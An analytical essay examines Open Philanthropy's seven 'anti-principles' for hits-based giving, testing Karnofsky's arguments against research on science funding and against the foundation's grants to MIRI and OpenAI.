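# Open Philanthropy's "anti-principles" for hits-based giving

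## What the 2016 post means by an anti-principle

In hits-based giving, a philanthropic funder backs many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few very large successes to do most of the good. Holden Karnofsky described the approach in an April 2016 post, "Hits-based Giving", on the website of Open Philanthropy, a foundation he co-founded. The post lists seven "anti-principles", which are rules that Karnofsky considers sound for much ordinary decision-making but that the foundation declines to follow when it is looking for hits.

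The foundation grew out of a charity evaluator with nearly the opposite approach. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld worked together at a hedge fund and could not find good advice on where to give, so in 2007 they started GiveWell, which recommends charities based on detailed published evidence. According to Karnofsky's *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017), GiveWell launched a research arm in 2011 that was open to any kind of giving. It joined forces with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and in 2014 the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017. Tuna and Moskovitz, who are a couple, intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. In 2016, Tuna and Karnofsky both had to approve every grant recommendation.

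Karnofsky left in April 2024. The foundation became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, by which time it had directed more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that Good Ventures remains the foundation's largest funding partner. It also dates the foundation's support for AI safety to 2015, when very few philanthropists took the subject seriously, and describes those early grants as highly speculative at the time. The grants are therefore a fair example of how the anti-principles work in practice.

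Karnofsky wrote the post partly for people who knew him from GiveWell. In a podcast interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (2018), by Wiblin and Harris, he said that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy have in some ways "opposite philosophies". GiveWell looks for charities that are proven, cost-effective and able to absorb more money. Open Philanthropy looks for causes that are important, tractable and neglected, meaning that they get little money and attention for their size. Several of the anti-principles are rules that a GiveWell donor would have expected Karnofsky to keep.

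### Expected value and the case for seeking hits

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In his post, Karnofsky explains the idea with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The safe grant is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The risky grant has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The expected value of the risky grant is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented. This is the same as the safe grant's, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either.

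This is a weaker position than the phrase "hits-based giving" suggests. The example removes a reason to avoid risky grants but gives no reason to favor them. If the risky grant could prevent only 4,000 deaths instead of 5,000, the safe grant would be better. Karnofsky accepts this, and calls the foundation "unusually agnostic" on whether big risks or proven programs are better. To prefer long shots, he needs reason to think that the risky grants actually on offer tend to be better than the safe ones, and he gives three.

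One argument for hits-based giving comes from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crop yields in poor countries, which many people regard as the start of the Green Revolution. By a common estimate, the Green Revolution saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, was the sole funder of crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily for a long time to change the American legal profession, with no way of predicting success, and according to the political scientist Steven Teles they did change it. Karnofsky argues that a portfolio with one such success and many similar failures would probably still have done very well per dollar. He picked these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. In May 2017 he told a New York audience that he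 might not share the conservative donors' goals, according to a transcript that GiveWell (2017) published.

Another reason for philanthropists to fund long shots is comparative advantage. They have less money than governments or investors, but they do not need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public. They can therefore fund unproven ideas, wait decades for results, and tolerate repeated failures, which other institutions do badly.

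Karnofsky's last argument is an analogy with venture capital, where an investor may back ten companies, lose everything on nine and still do very well overall because of the tenth. A foundation also divides a fixed sum among projects with wildly varying outcomes, and Karnofsky thinks the approach suits philanthropy even better than investing because a foundation doesn't need to make a profit. This is his weakest argument. Peter Hurford, who proposed an empirical test of the idea in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, found the analogy plausible but pointed out that non-profit incentives are noticeably worse and that investment firms may research their bets more thoroughly than Open Philanthropy does. A foundation also has no equivalent of a venture fund's returns, which show whether the gains on successful bets exceeded the losses on the others.

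### The seven rules

Karnofsky defines an anti-principle as a principle "sound for much decision-making, but not appropriate for hits-based giving". A rule that is bad everywhere would not qualify, and the rules on the list still apply outside hits-based giving. Tuna and Moskovitz, for instance, kept giving to GiveWell's top charities, which are chosen for the strong evidence behind them.

Karnofsky writes each item in the form "We don't ___", and the blank holds the rule that the foundation sets aside. In his order, and nearly in his words, the foundation does not:

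1. require a strong evidence base before funding something;
2. seek a high probability of success;
3. defer to expert opinion or conventional wisdom, though it does try to be informed about them;
4. avoid controversial positions or adversarial situations;
5. expect to be able to justify itself fully in writing;
6. put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, intellectual "bubbles" or "echo chambers";
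7. avoid the superficial appearance, which comes with some real risk, of being overconfident and underinformed.

None of the seven sentences that begin "We don't" prohibits a grant, though they can be mistaken for limits on risky grants. For example, "we don't require strong evidence" rejects the usual rule, "make no grant without strong evidence", so projects with thin evidence can be considered alongside those with excellent evidence. It gives a grant investigator (the staff member who examines a possible grant and recommends for or against it) no reason to prefer thin evidence, just as the item on odds of success gives no reason to turn down the grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths.

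The wording is easiest to misread where the rule is itself about avoiding something. "We don't: avoid controversial positions" is a double negative that means the foundation may take controversial positions. A reader who misses one of the negatives while skimming will think the foundation avoids controversy, the reverse of what Karnofsky wrote. The item on conflicts of interest can be misread in the same way, with worse consequences. A reader who notices only "we don't" and "conflicts of interest" may conclude that the foundation bans such conflicts, when Karnofsky is explaining why it will accept some of them.

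He still sets limits on grants, both in the wording of the anti-principles and in a separate set of working principles. Rejecting "extremely high weight" still allows a good deal of weight, and several of the other items are also qualified. The working principles are rules the foundation does adopt in order to do hits-based giving well, such as considering how much damage a project could do if it turned out to be misguided.

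In a footnote to the passage on conflicts of interest, Open Philanthropy says that it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organizations in August 2017 and updated the post to match. The footnote mentions no other change. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, some of the public disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees, so the foundation removed most of the old ones from its website but still requires investigators to disclose relevant relationships internally. A repost on an online forum for the effective altruism movement, to which Karnofsky and many of his staff belonged, also has the edited wording, so both copies differ slightly from what Karnofsky published in April 2016. Coefficient Giving now keeps the post on its site as "Hits-Based Giving (2016)", with a note that some of the content may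 be outdated. The site also has a rewritten *Hits-Based Giving* page, which has no list of anti-principles.

### Whether the argument behind the list works

Karnofsky supports the individual items with reasons of their own, but he also offers one general argument for all seven. A principle suits hits-based giving, he says, only if it is compatible with the best giving opportunities imaginable, the ones that might resemble the Green Revolution. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

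Premise 1: The foundation's aim is to do as much good as possible in expectation.

Premise 2: A small number of enormous successes account for a large share of the good that philanthropy does.

Premise 3: Certain ordinary rules, applied consistently, would have blocked the biggest successes.

Conclusion: Those rules are unsuitable for a foundation with this aim.

The foundation is free to choose the aim in Premise 1. Karnofsky says only that he suspects Premise 2 is true. Premise 3 looks solid for the cases he cites. He told a San Francisco audience in June 2017 that if anyone had asked the Rockefeller Foundation to prove in advance that its crop research would succeed, any such proof would have been wrong (transcript, GiveWell 2017). The government would not pay for research on the pill because it was so controversial.

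The last step of the argument leaves out the failures. A rule that would have blocked the great successes would also have blocked a great many failures. In the example of the two imaginary grants, a foundation with $100 million could make 100 grants, and 100 safe ones would prevent 50,000 deaths. If a tenth of the risky projects are hits, 100 of them would also prevent 50,000 deaths on average, so a rule forbidding them would make no difference to the expected total. If only one in twenty is a hit, the risky projects would prevent 25,000 deaths on average, and the rule would double the good done even though it blocked every hit. If one in five is a hit, they would prevent 100,000, and the rule would halve the good done.

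In general, a rule of this sort reduces expected good only if

p × V > S

where p is the share of hits among the projects that the rule excludes, V is the value of a hit, and S is the value of whatever the money would otherwise have done. With V at 5,000 deaths and S at 500, p has to exceed 10%. If failures do harm instead of merely accomplishing nothing, the bar rises. With each failure causing 100 deaths, p has to be nearly 12%.

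The Green Revolution and the pill are evidence that V can be huge. They are close to no evidence about p. Premise 2 does not help either, because hits can supply all the good in a portfolio that was a bad use of money. (Nearly all the money that lottery players win comes from a few tickets, and buying lottery tickets is still a losing proposition.)

Karnofsky acknowledges at least part of this in a footnote to the 2016 post. He grants that there is "some possibility of survivorship bias", the error of judging a strategy by its successes because its failures have been forgotten, and that one would want to know how many projects failed for each one that succeeded. He replies that the examples "aren't drawn from a huge space of possibilities". He thinks each of these philanthropists would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent ones interested in their issue, even before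 they made their gifts.

That reply has some force, because if a list of ten funders produces one Green Revolution, the odds per funder cannot be tiny. But a rule about evidence or controversy applies to projects, not funders, and a large foundation funds many projects. The reply also takes the issues as given. Contraception and crop yields come to mind because something enormous happened there, and there may be many other issues, each with its own short list of prominent donors, where nothing did. The way Karnofsky found his cases adds to this worry. He told Wiblin and Harris that he started with a casebook of a hundred philanthropic successes and looked for patterns in it. He called the case studies "cherry-picked" himself, though he added that the foundation had since paid historians to check some of the more interesting ones.

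Hurford proposed to settle the matter by adding up the biggest hits of the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000 and dividing by everything those foundations had spent. If the result roughly matched GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, Hurford would be "pretty convinced". Hurford offered $1,500 for the work, later raised to $2,000. The project stalled in August 2017 because most of the foundations had no public digital grant records, and those that existed typically began after 2000. Hurford did see one encouraging sign in Open Philanthropy's own early spending. Campaigns to get hens out of cages had received about $7.2 million, or 12.5% of its grants outside GiveWell's charities, and might arguably count as a hit if the companies kept their promises.

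When someone at the San Francisco event asked whether hits-based giving had the higher expected value, Karnofsky said he did not know which approach was better and that much of the point was to try it and track the results. He thought it was hopeless to work out the historical return because "it's too hard to find all the things that didn't work," according to GiveWell's transcript. His answer is a reasonable case for an experiment by a funder with billions to give away, but it falls well short of showing that the seven rules are unsuitable.

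His best reply is probably that the share of hits among the excluded projects depends on how well the staff choose among them, since nobody proposes to fund those projects at random. Hurford similarly argues that with poor selection, hits-based giving becomes random giving, and its average result may well be worse than that of the best global poverty charities. Karnofsky told the San Francisco audience that a donor with neither deep knowledge of a field nor a trusted expert in it will probably just find projects that look exciting and that other funders would have funded anyway. On this view, giving up a rule such as "require strong evidence" makes sense only for a funder that has some other way of telling a promising long shot from a bad one.

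## Evidence, odds of success and expert opinion, tested on the grants to MIRI

Funders usually judge projects by looking at the evidence, estimating the odds of success and asking experts. The first three anti-principles concern these methods. Open Philanthropy still uses all three methods to inform its decisions, but it can fund a project that fails any of these tests.

### What the foundation drops and what it keeps

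In Open Philanthropy's 2016 post, Karnofsky argues against the ordinary rule of funding a project only when good evidence already supports it. Good evidence usually takes a long and well-funded effort to produce, he says, so a funder that insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already paid to explore thoroughly. Some work, such as scientific research or attempts to influence policy, is also hard to test in advance. Karnofsky thinks most of philanthropy's past hits had no strong evidence directly predicting success, though evidence probably helped in less direct ways.

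Evidence and crowding are less closely linked than this suggests. GiveWell's top charities have strong evidence behind them and can still absorb more money, so a funder that requires evidence can still find neglected work. But it can't fund anything that nobody has tested yet, and Karnofsky only has to show that much to make his case.

A second ordinary rule is to prefer projects that will probably work. Karnofsky drops it for much the same reason. Justifying a high probability of a fairly large effect usually takes strong evidence, so a funder that no longer requires such evidence can't reasonably require a high chance of success. The foundation is open to work that is more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the successes are big enough to make up for the failures.

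The third rule is to defer to experts or to conventional wisdom. Karnofsky thinks following it would lead the foundation away from neglected causes. He also thinks early work that changes expert opinion on an important topic would be a strong candidate for a hit. He keeps more of this rule than of the other two. Staff should know what the experts think, and where experts disagree, staff should learn enough about the arguments to side with some of them. If no expert agrees with the foundation, he considers that a bad sign.

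This last condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because Karnofsky counts anyone with a lot of experience with the issue as an expert, and people seldom spend years on an idea they think is worthless. Almost any odd idea with a few devoted researchers will therefore have "experts" who agree with it. The condition would be much stricter if it required agreement from someone with no stake in the idea.

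### Ideas that are neglected for good reason

An idea may lack funding because it is bad. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022), a survey of research on grants, discusses this problem for "white spaces", areas of science that have received little attention. It is often hard to tell whether such an area lacks good opportunities or only money. A lack of funding can also slow an area's progress, which makes funders avoid it.

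In Open Philanthropy's post, Karnofsky warns that a funder who goes by superficial excitement and picks projects nobody else supports will be biased toward ones that others turned down for good reasons. He again recommends deep knowledge of the field, or trust in someone who has it, along with an understanding of what other funders are doing. Checking the staff's judgment against results would be useful, but it is hard to do when the odds of success are low.

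Suppose a funder believes each of its grants has a 10% chance of being a hit. If the true chance is p and the grants succeed or fail independently, the chance that n grants produce no hit is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True chance of a hit | No hit in 10 grants | No hit in 30 grants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% |

Ten failures in a row are thus unremarkable even if the funder is right, though they are some evidence against it. Someone who began by thinking that success rates of 10% and 1% were equally likely should now assign a 72% probability to the 1% rate, which is far from proof. Smaller errors are even harder to detect. Ten failures barely distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 5%, even though the lower rate halves the good done.

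Thirty failures would raise that 72% to 95%. But a foundation may need years to make thirty comparable grants in one cause, and decades may pass before anyone knows which of them were hits. Grants in one cause also tend to rest on the same assumptions, so they are likely to fail together, and an observer learns less from thirty of them than from thirty independent grants. A single success isn't conclusive either, because a funder whose true rate is 1% still has about a 10% chance of at least one hit in ten tries.

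There is some evidence that people can pick long shots with skill. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* covers more than 8,000 potential deals at one early-stage investment firm. The start-ups that the firm scored and backed did better than those it scored and turned down, which did better than those it never scored. The firm's money may have helped the ones it backed. The selection was noisy, and only 13% of the backed companies later raised more than $25 million in venture capital. A foundation has far fewer cases to learn from and no measure of success as convenient as later fundraising.

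### Failure and novelty in science funding

Science funders have faced these questions for longer, and economists have studied how they handle them. Azoulay and Li conclude that research funders need patience and a tolerance for failure. Some of the best evidence comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which opens with the geneticist Mario Capecchi. In 1980 Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two and strongly advised dropping the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third anyway, and it won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize.

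One such story is weak evidence, so Azoulay and colleagues compared two groups of life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, had appointed 73 of them between 1993 and 1995. The other 393 had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on outside grants, especially from the NIH. HHMI funds people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time. It is lenient at the first review and gives anyone it drops two more years of funding. NIH grants pay for specified projects, and failure is much more likely to prevent renewal.

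After adjusting for differences between the groups, the economists estimated that HHMI appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. The HHMI scientists also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. The scientists were not assigned at random, and HHMI's research budgets were lavish, so the method of funding may not explain the whole difference. The flops are the most persuasive part of the result, because if HHMI had merely picked rising stars, one would expect more successes but not more failures.

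This supports dropping the demand for high odds more than it supports dropping the demand for evidence. HHMI asked for a lot of evidence about the candidate, though not for proof that a project would work. Its jury looked for an independent research program and a high-impact paper that the candidate's old mentor had not co-authored. The second review was also much more sensitive to performance than the first.

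It is less clear whether experts are unfair to new ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment in a medical school's grant competition, where 142 researchers each scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them. To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues counted how many pairs of a proposal's subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised the scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored poorly. Boudreau and colleagues suspect that experts misjudge ideas that don't fit what they already know, but could not rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average.

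The same experiment gives a reason to listen to specialists. Evaluators whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower on a ten-point scale than those whose work was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that specialists see more of a proposal's flaws.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 rounds of NIH funding from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways, such as how far scientists had moved from their own earlier work. On every measure, the renewal rate was 4 to 11 percentage points lower for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the safest tenth. Novel research, however, had a higher renewal rate, so risk and novelty are different, and reviewers may penalize only risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that risky work may deserve some extra scrutiny, but they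 suspect that the NIH applies too much, partly because the risky grants that were renewed produced papers that patents cited more often.

None of this is much reason for a funder to ignore experts. Azoulay and Li also describe Ginther and Heggeness's study of an NIH fellowship program in which administrators sometimes overrode the reviewers' scores. The applicants the administrators promoted later won less research funding than the ones they passed over.

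### The 2016 grant to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned to full-time technical research on AI safety in 2013. Its main program, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical. Much of it concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, and its work often fell between fields, so few people were clearly qualified to judge it.

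Open Philanthropy went to unusual lengths to judge MIRI's research, and described the process when it announced the grant in 2016. MIRI chose five of its best recent papers and results. Four of them existed in writing, and each of these was reviewed by two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, who were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also reviewed these four as outsiders. The fifth was a new result on "logical induction", a proposed solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. It had no outside reviewer because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Instead, MIRI presented it to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's program officer for AI risk, who then reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and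 advisors then met for a full day.

With one notable exception, the reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Most advisors did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, so their doubt looks well placed.

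MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked the time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence against its work. But the same argument would protect bad research equally well, and a funder that accepted it in full could never learn anything from a review. Open Philanthropy took a middle course by treating its own assessment as uncertain. It also noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors.

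The foundation had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead. Its main argument for giving anything was that the research could be very valuable if the reviewers were wrong, and that few other funders were likely to pay for it. This is hits-based reasoning, and the foundation relaxed all three rules. It had no strong evidence that the research was useful, it didn't think success was likely, and most of its advisors were unconvinced.

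Some of the other reasons had little to do with a low chance of success. The advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early writing on the value alignment problem, roughly the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend. The foundation also wanted to compensate MIRI for the staff time the review had taken. MIRI might therefore have received a smaller grant even from a funder that followed all three ordinary rules.

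Open Philanthropy was also more careful than the anti-principles require. They don't oblige a funder to commission reviews from eight outside academics, or to cut a grant by two-thirds because the reviews are poor. The foundation thought that a case existed for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year, and it picked the one that would best signal its attitude to MIRI. Venture investing offers a better defense of the smaller sum against the objection that it was a compromise, and that a good long shot deserves the full amount and a bad one nothing. Azoulay and Li point out that venture investors often start with a small amount, which lets them take a risk on an early project and still walk away if it shows no promise. A funder that can't wait decades for a hit can likewise start small and at least look at the next batch of research.

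### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017, sooner than it had planned to decide again, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. That annual rate was two and a half times that of the first grant and close to the $1.5 million the foundation had turned down the year before. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the money was conditional on MIRI raising an equal amount from other supporters. MIRI called the grant by far the largest contribution it had received.

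The change was largely due to one very favorable review of the logical induction work, written by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. The foundation had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. On balance, its advisors' opinions still left it skeptical, but it concluded that the case for a "nontrivial chance" of the research being extremely valuable was now much more robust. It said that it would not normally make such a grant on the strength of one review, and that MIRI's history and distinctive views also counted. It had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement.

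This fits Karnofsky's rule about experts almost exactly. He wanted the foundation to be able to side with particular experts when experts disagree, and here it gave great weight to one reviewer who disagreed with the general view of its advisors. The reviewer also met a stricter standard than Karnofsky's broad definition of an expert, because the reviewer's reputation did not come from MIRI's kind of work.

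One worry is that a funder who keeps asking for reviews will eventually find a reviewer who admires the work, even if it is weak. If ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of admiring a weak piece of work, the chance that at least one of them will is 65%. This is less of a worry here because the new review dealt with a result that no outside academic had assessed in 2016.

*Catching outliers*, by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, found that major venture capital firms will make an early-stage investment if a single partner champions it, but use majority votes for later-stage companies. Their model suggests that the one-champion rule is best when a few projects are worth vastly more than the rest. Scientists seem to have similar instincts. *Choose Your Moments*, by Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, found that scientists prefer to fund projects that reviewers disagree about, and that this preference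 is strongest among those who know the subject best.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) offers opposing evidence from 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang asked which of them the conference should have accepted if it had taken 10% more papers. Judged by later citations, choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer would have worked about as well as a lottery, while choosing papers with the best average score would have done nearly 8 percentile points better.

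That counts against the idea that a lone admirer usually knows something the others have missed. It matters less to a funder looking for hits, because Wang scored each paper by its citation percentile. On that scale, the most cited paper of the decade counts for only slightly more than one that just makes the top 5%. If lone admirers were good at spotting very rare masterpieces and bad at judging everything else, Wang's averages would hardly show it, though there is no direct evidence that they have this skill.

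In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned a more thorough reassessment after two years. It expected to need a stronger, easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit from MIRI's work. In 2019 it recommended a further $2,652,500 over two years, which brought the three grants to about $6.9 million. It reported no new evidence of this kind and said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

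A committee set the amount of the 2019 grant by combining its members' judgments. This departed from Karnofsky's advice in 2016 to have as few decision-makers as possible, because a compromise among many people is likely to be defensible but unlikely to have an extraordinary upside. The evidence for MIRI's research was still thin, and the foundation's view of it was still mixed.

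## Controversy, written justification, conflicts of interest and appearances, tested on the grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy could ask experts to review MIRI's papers, but experts are less help with the other four anti-principles, which cover whether to take sides in a public dispute, how fully to explain a grant, how far to trust friends, and how much to worry about looking foolish. All four issues came up in March 2017, when the foundation recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a small nonprofit AI laboratory.

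### Controversial grants

Many funders prefer to stay out of public fights, and Karnofsky sees two good reasons for this. If intelligent and well-meaning people disagree with you, you should be less sure that you are right. And when two groups spend money opposing each other, their efforts may cancel out, though both could have spent the money on something they agree on, such as helping poor people directly. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 post, he says these arguments give some reason to prefer GiveWell's top charities. Other things being equal, the foundation would also rather avoid such fights, but he sets both arguments aside when it is looking for hits.

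He reasons that a funder can multiply its effect by changing social norms or the minds of key decision-makers, and somebody usually objects to that. Custom or a well-organized group also often stands in the way of work on neglected issues. Each of the historical hits he cites involved some controversy.

Setting the argument from disagreement aside goes further than he needs to. Suppose a funder backs one side of a dispute, and victory would do an amount of good V if that side is right and an equal amount of harm if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the expected value of winning is

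qV − (1 − q)V = (2q − 1)V

A funder can expect 80% of V from a win if it is 90% sure, but only 20% if it is 60% sure. Intelligent opposition is a reason to lower q, however large V is. A funder looking for hits can still take controversial positions, but it should count the disagreement against them.

The foundation's willingness to be controversial also depended on its donors. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It said that rapid growth had overstretched its leaders, and that it wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. Good Ventures, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, made this decision, and it acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities. The areas affected included the welfare of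 wild animals and invertebrates, and the possible moral status of digital minds, which the staff had wanted to explore. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider grants on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, gave a harsher explanation in 2025. He argued that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what the foundation could fund. According to Habryka, a project now had to be obviously safe for the donors' reputation, because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka has a stake in the dispute, since the foundation had cut some of Lightcone's funding. Moskovitz had objected that this kind of account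 was too simple, and stressed that his time and energy were limited.

The two explanations overlap, because defending an unpopular grant takes time and energy. Either way, Good Ventures gave up work that it thought had some value, for reasons other than money. Karnofsky discusses controversy as if the foundation were a single decision-maker, but its staff could relax the ordinary rule only as far as its donors would accept.

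### Justifying a grant in writing

Karnofsky fears that making only grants that can be fully defended in writing would distort a funder's choices. Staff would think ahead to the public writeup and avoid any case that was complex or relied on many scattered pieces of information. His example is macroeconomic stabilization policy, which tries to smooth out booms and recessions. He considers it enormously important and thinks parts of it are neglected because the subject is so hard to explain.

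The foundation therefore separated the decision to make a grant from the public explanation of it. Staff recommended a grant in an internal writeup, and other staff turned that writeup into a public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic ideas. Staff still had to argue for grants in writing, but the foundation no longer expected outsiders to find the arguments complete or convincing. It wanted readers to learn at least the main pros and cons, the key premises, the process, and how they might reach a confident view of their own.

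Explaining unusual ideas takes a lot of time. Karnofsky spent more than 70 hours, on top of his colleagues' time, on two blog posts about the risks of AI that gave only a broad outline of the foundation's thinking. He reported this later in 2016, in a post on information sharing that also announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Publicity could also do harm in controversial areas, where opponents might learn what grantees were planning or harass the people involved. On AI, the foundation expected to strike some people as anti-technology and alarmist, and others as technology-obsessed and overconfident. It would still list most grants in a public database, but in rare cases it would delay publishing even the date, amount and recipient.

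The time it takes to write is a good reason to write less. Karnofsky's other reason is more troubling: he found that the general public offered few helpful criticisms because it never saw the full case. He said that the foundation relied on the communities that knew the issues best for most of its critical feedback, and its staff also had most of their friends in those communities. A funder that explains less to outsiders depends more on criticism from insiders, so it has more reason to worry about echo chambers.

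### Conflicts of interest and echo chambers

Funders usually try to keep people from deciding on grants to their friends and relatives. Careful ones also try to avoid intellectual "bubbles", groups of like-minded people who reinforce each other's views and hear few counterarguments. Karnofsky objects only to putting "extremely high weight" on avoiding these problems, so both still count against a grant.

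Karnofsky argues that the foundation would lose too much under a stricter rule. It hires specialists partly for their connections, so they are often friends with the people best suited to advise them or receive grants. He used himself as an example, since he shared a house with people who had similar interests and spent much of his time with those whose values and ways of thinking he found closest to his own. Asking his friends not to advise him or seek grants would have shut out some of the people whose opinions he valued most. A few projects may do most of the good, so losing those people's ideas could dramatically lower the expected value of the foundation's work.

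Karnofsky admits that such ties greatly raise the risk of bias. He thinks this would be a major problem for a funder seeking the grants with the strongest evidence, but is less sure about a funder seeking hits. The problem is probably worse for the funder seeking hits. Other people can check strong evidence, which limits how much friendship can bias a decision. The case for a long shot depends much more on someone's judgment, and a run of failures would barely reveal that affection for a grantee had inflated the estimated odds of success.

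The foundation tried to reduce the risk in five ways. Its staff aimed to:

1. always disclose relevant connections to the decision-makers;
2. always look hard for opposing views before deciding, and give the best counterarguments strong consideration;
3. understand the most important issues themselves, as far as practical, instead of relying on the judgment of friends and advisors;
4. always ask themselves how their relationships might be distorting their view;
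5. get input from staff who had no relevant conflicts or social ties.

None of these measures takes the decision away from the person with the conflict of interest. Karnofsky shows why a foundation shouldn't forbid friends to offer ideas, but it could hear a friend's idea and let somebody else decide on it. He does not discuss that option in the passage. Even with all five measures in place, he expected to recommend some grants that his friends strongly supported and hardly anyone outside their circle found interesting.

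*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) offers some evidence on the trade-off from medical research. It examines whether NIH reviewers are better informed about research close to their own, more biased toward it, or both. An earlier draft (Li, 2013) uses data on almost 100,000 grant applications. Li counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

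Li judged an application's quality by later citations to papers on the same research. This worked even for rejected applications, because scientists often apply when the research is nearly finished and publish it anyway. Li then compared applicants who were connected to the same number of reviewers on a committee but to different numbers of its permanent members, who have more influence than the temporary ones.

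In the draft, each additional connected permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. But connected reviewers were also better at recognizing good research, and this slightly outweighed their bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) estimates that excluding them would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

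Li's results mildly support Karnofsky, mostly on intellectual bubbles. Citing someone's work is very different from sharing a house with them, and friendship doesn't necessarily bring the same expertise. NIH committees also have dozens of members who all vote on an application, so one biased reviewer has limited power, whereas at Open Philanthropy in 2016, two people approved every grant. The results are a good reason to listen to well-connected advisors but give little support for letting them decide. Li also worried that a clubby field could discourage newcomers from entering, which a comparison of existing applicants would not reveal.

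In August 2017, Open Philanthropy decided to stop routinely disclosing relationships to the public, so outsiders can no longer routinely check whether its grants go to friends. It kept a few old disclosures that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand a grant, and it may still publish new ones that would help other donors learn.

The internal rules now go further than Karnofsky's five measures. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, grant investigators list their relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends how to handle each conflict. Telling the other approvers may be enough, or the foundation may require an independent reviewer or recuse the investigator. Recusal is not automatic, even for a close relative. It depends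 on the strength of the conflict, the risk of bias or apparent unfairness, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available.

### Looking overconfident and being overconfident

Karnofsky also expects a hits-based funder to often look overconfident and underinformed, which most funders try to avoid. His ideal hit begins with an extremely important idea whose potential the foundation sees but most of the world does not. To outsiders, funding it would look like a bet based on speculation, thin evidence and a self-reinforcing bubble.

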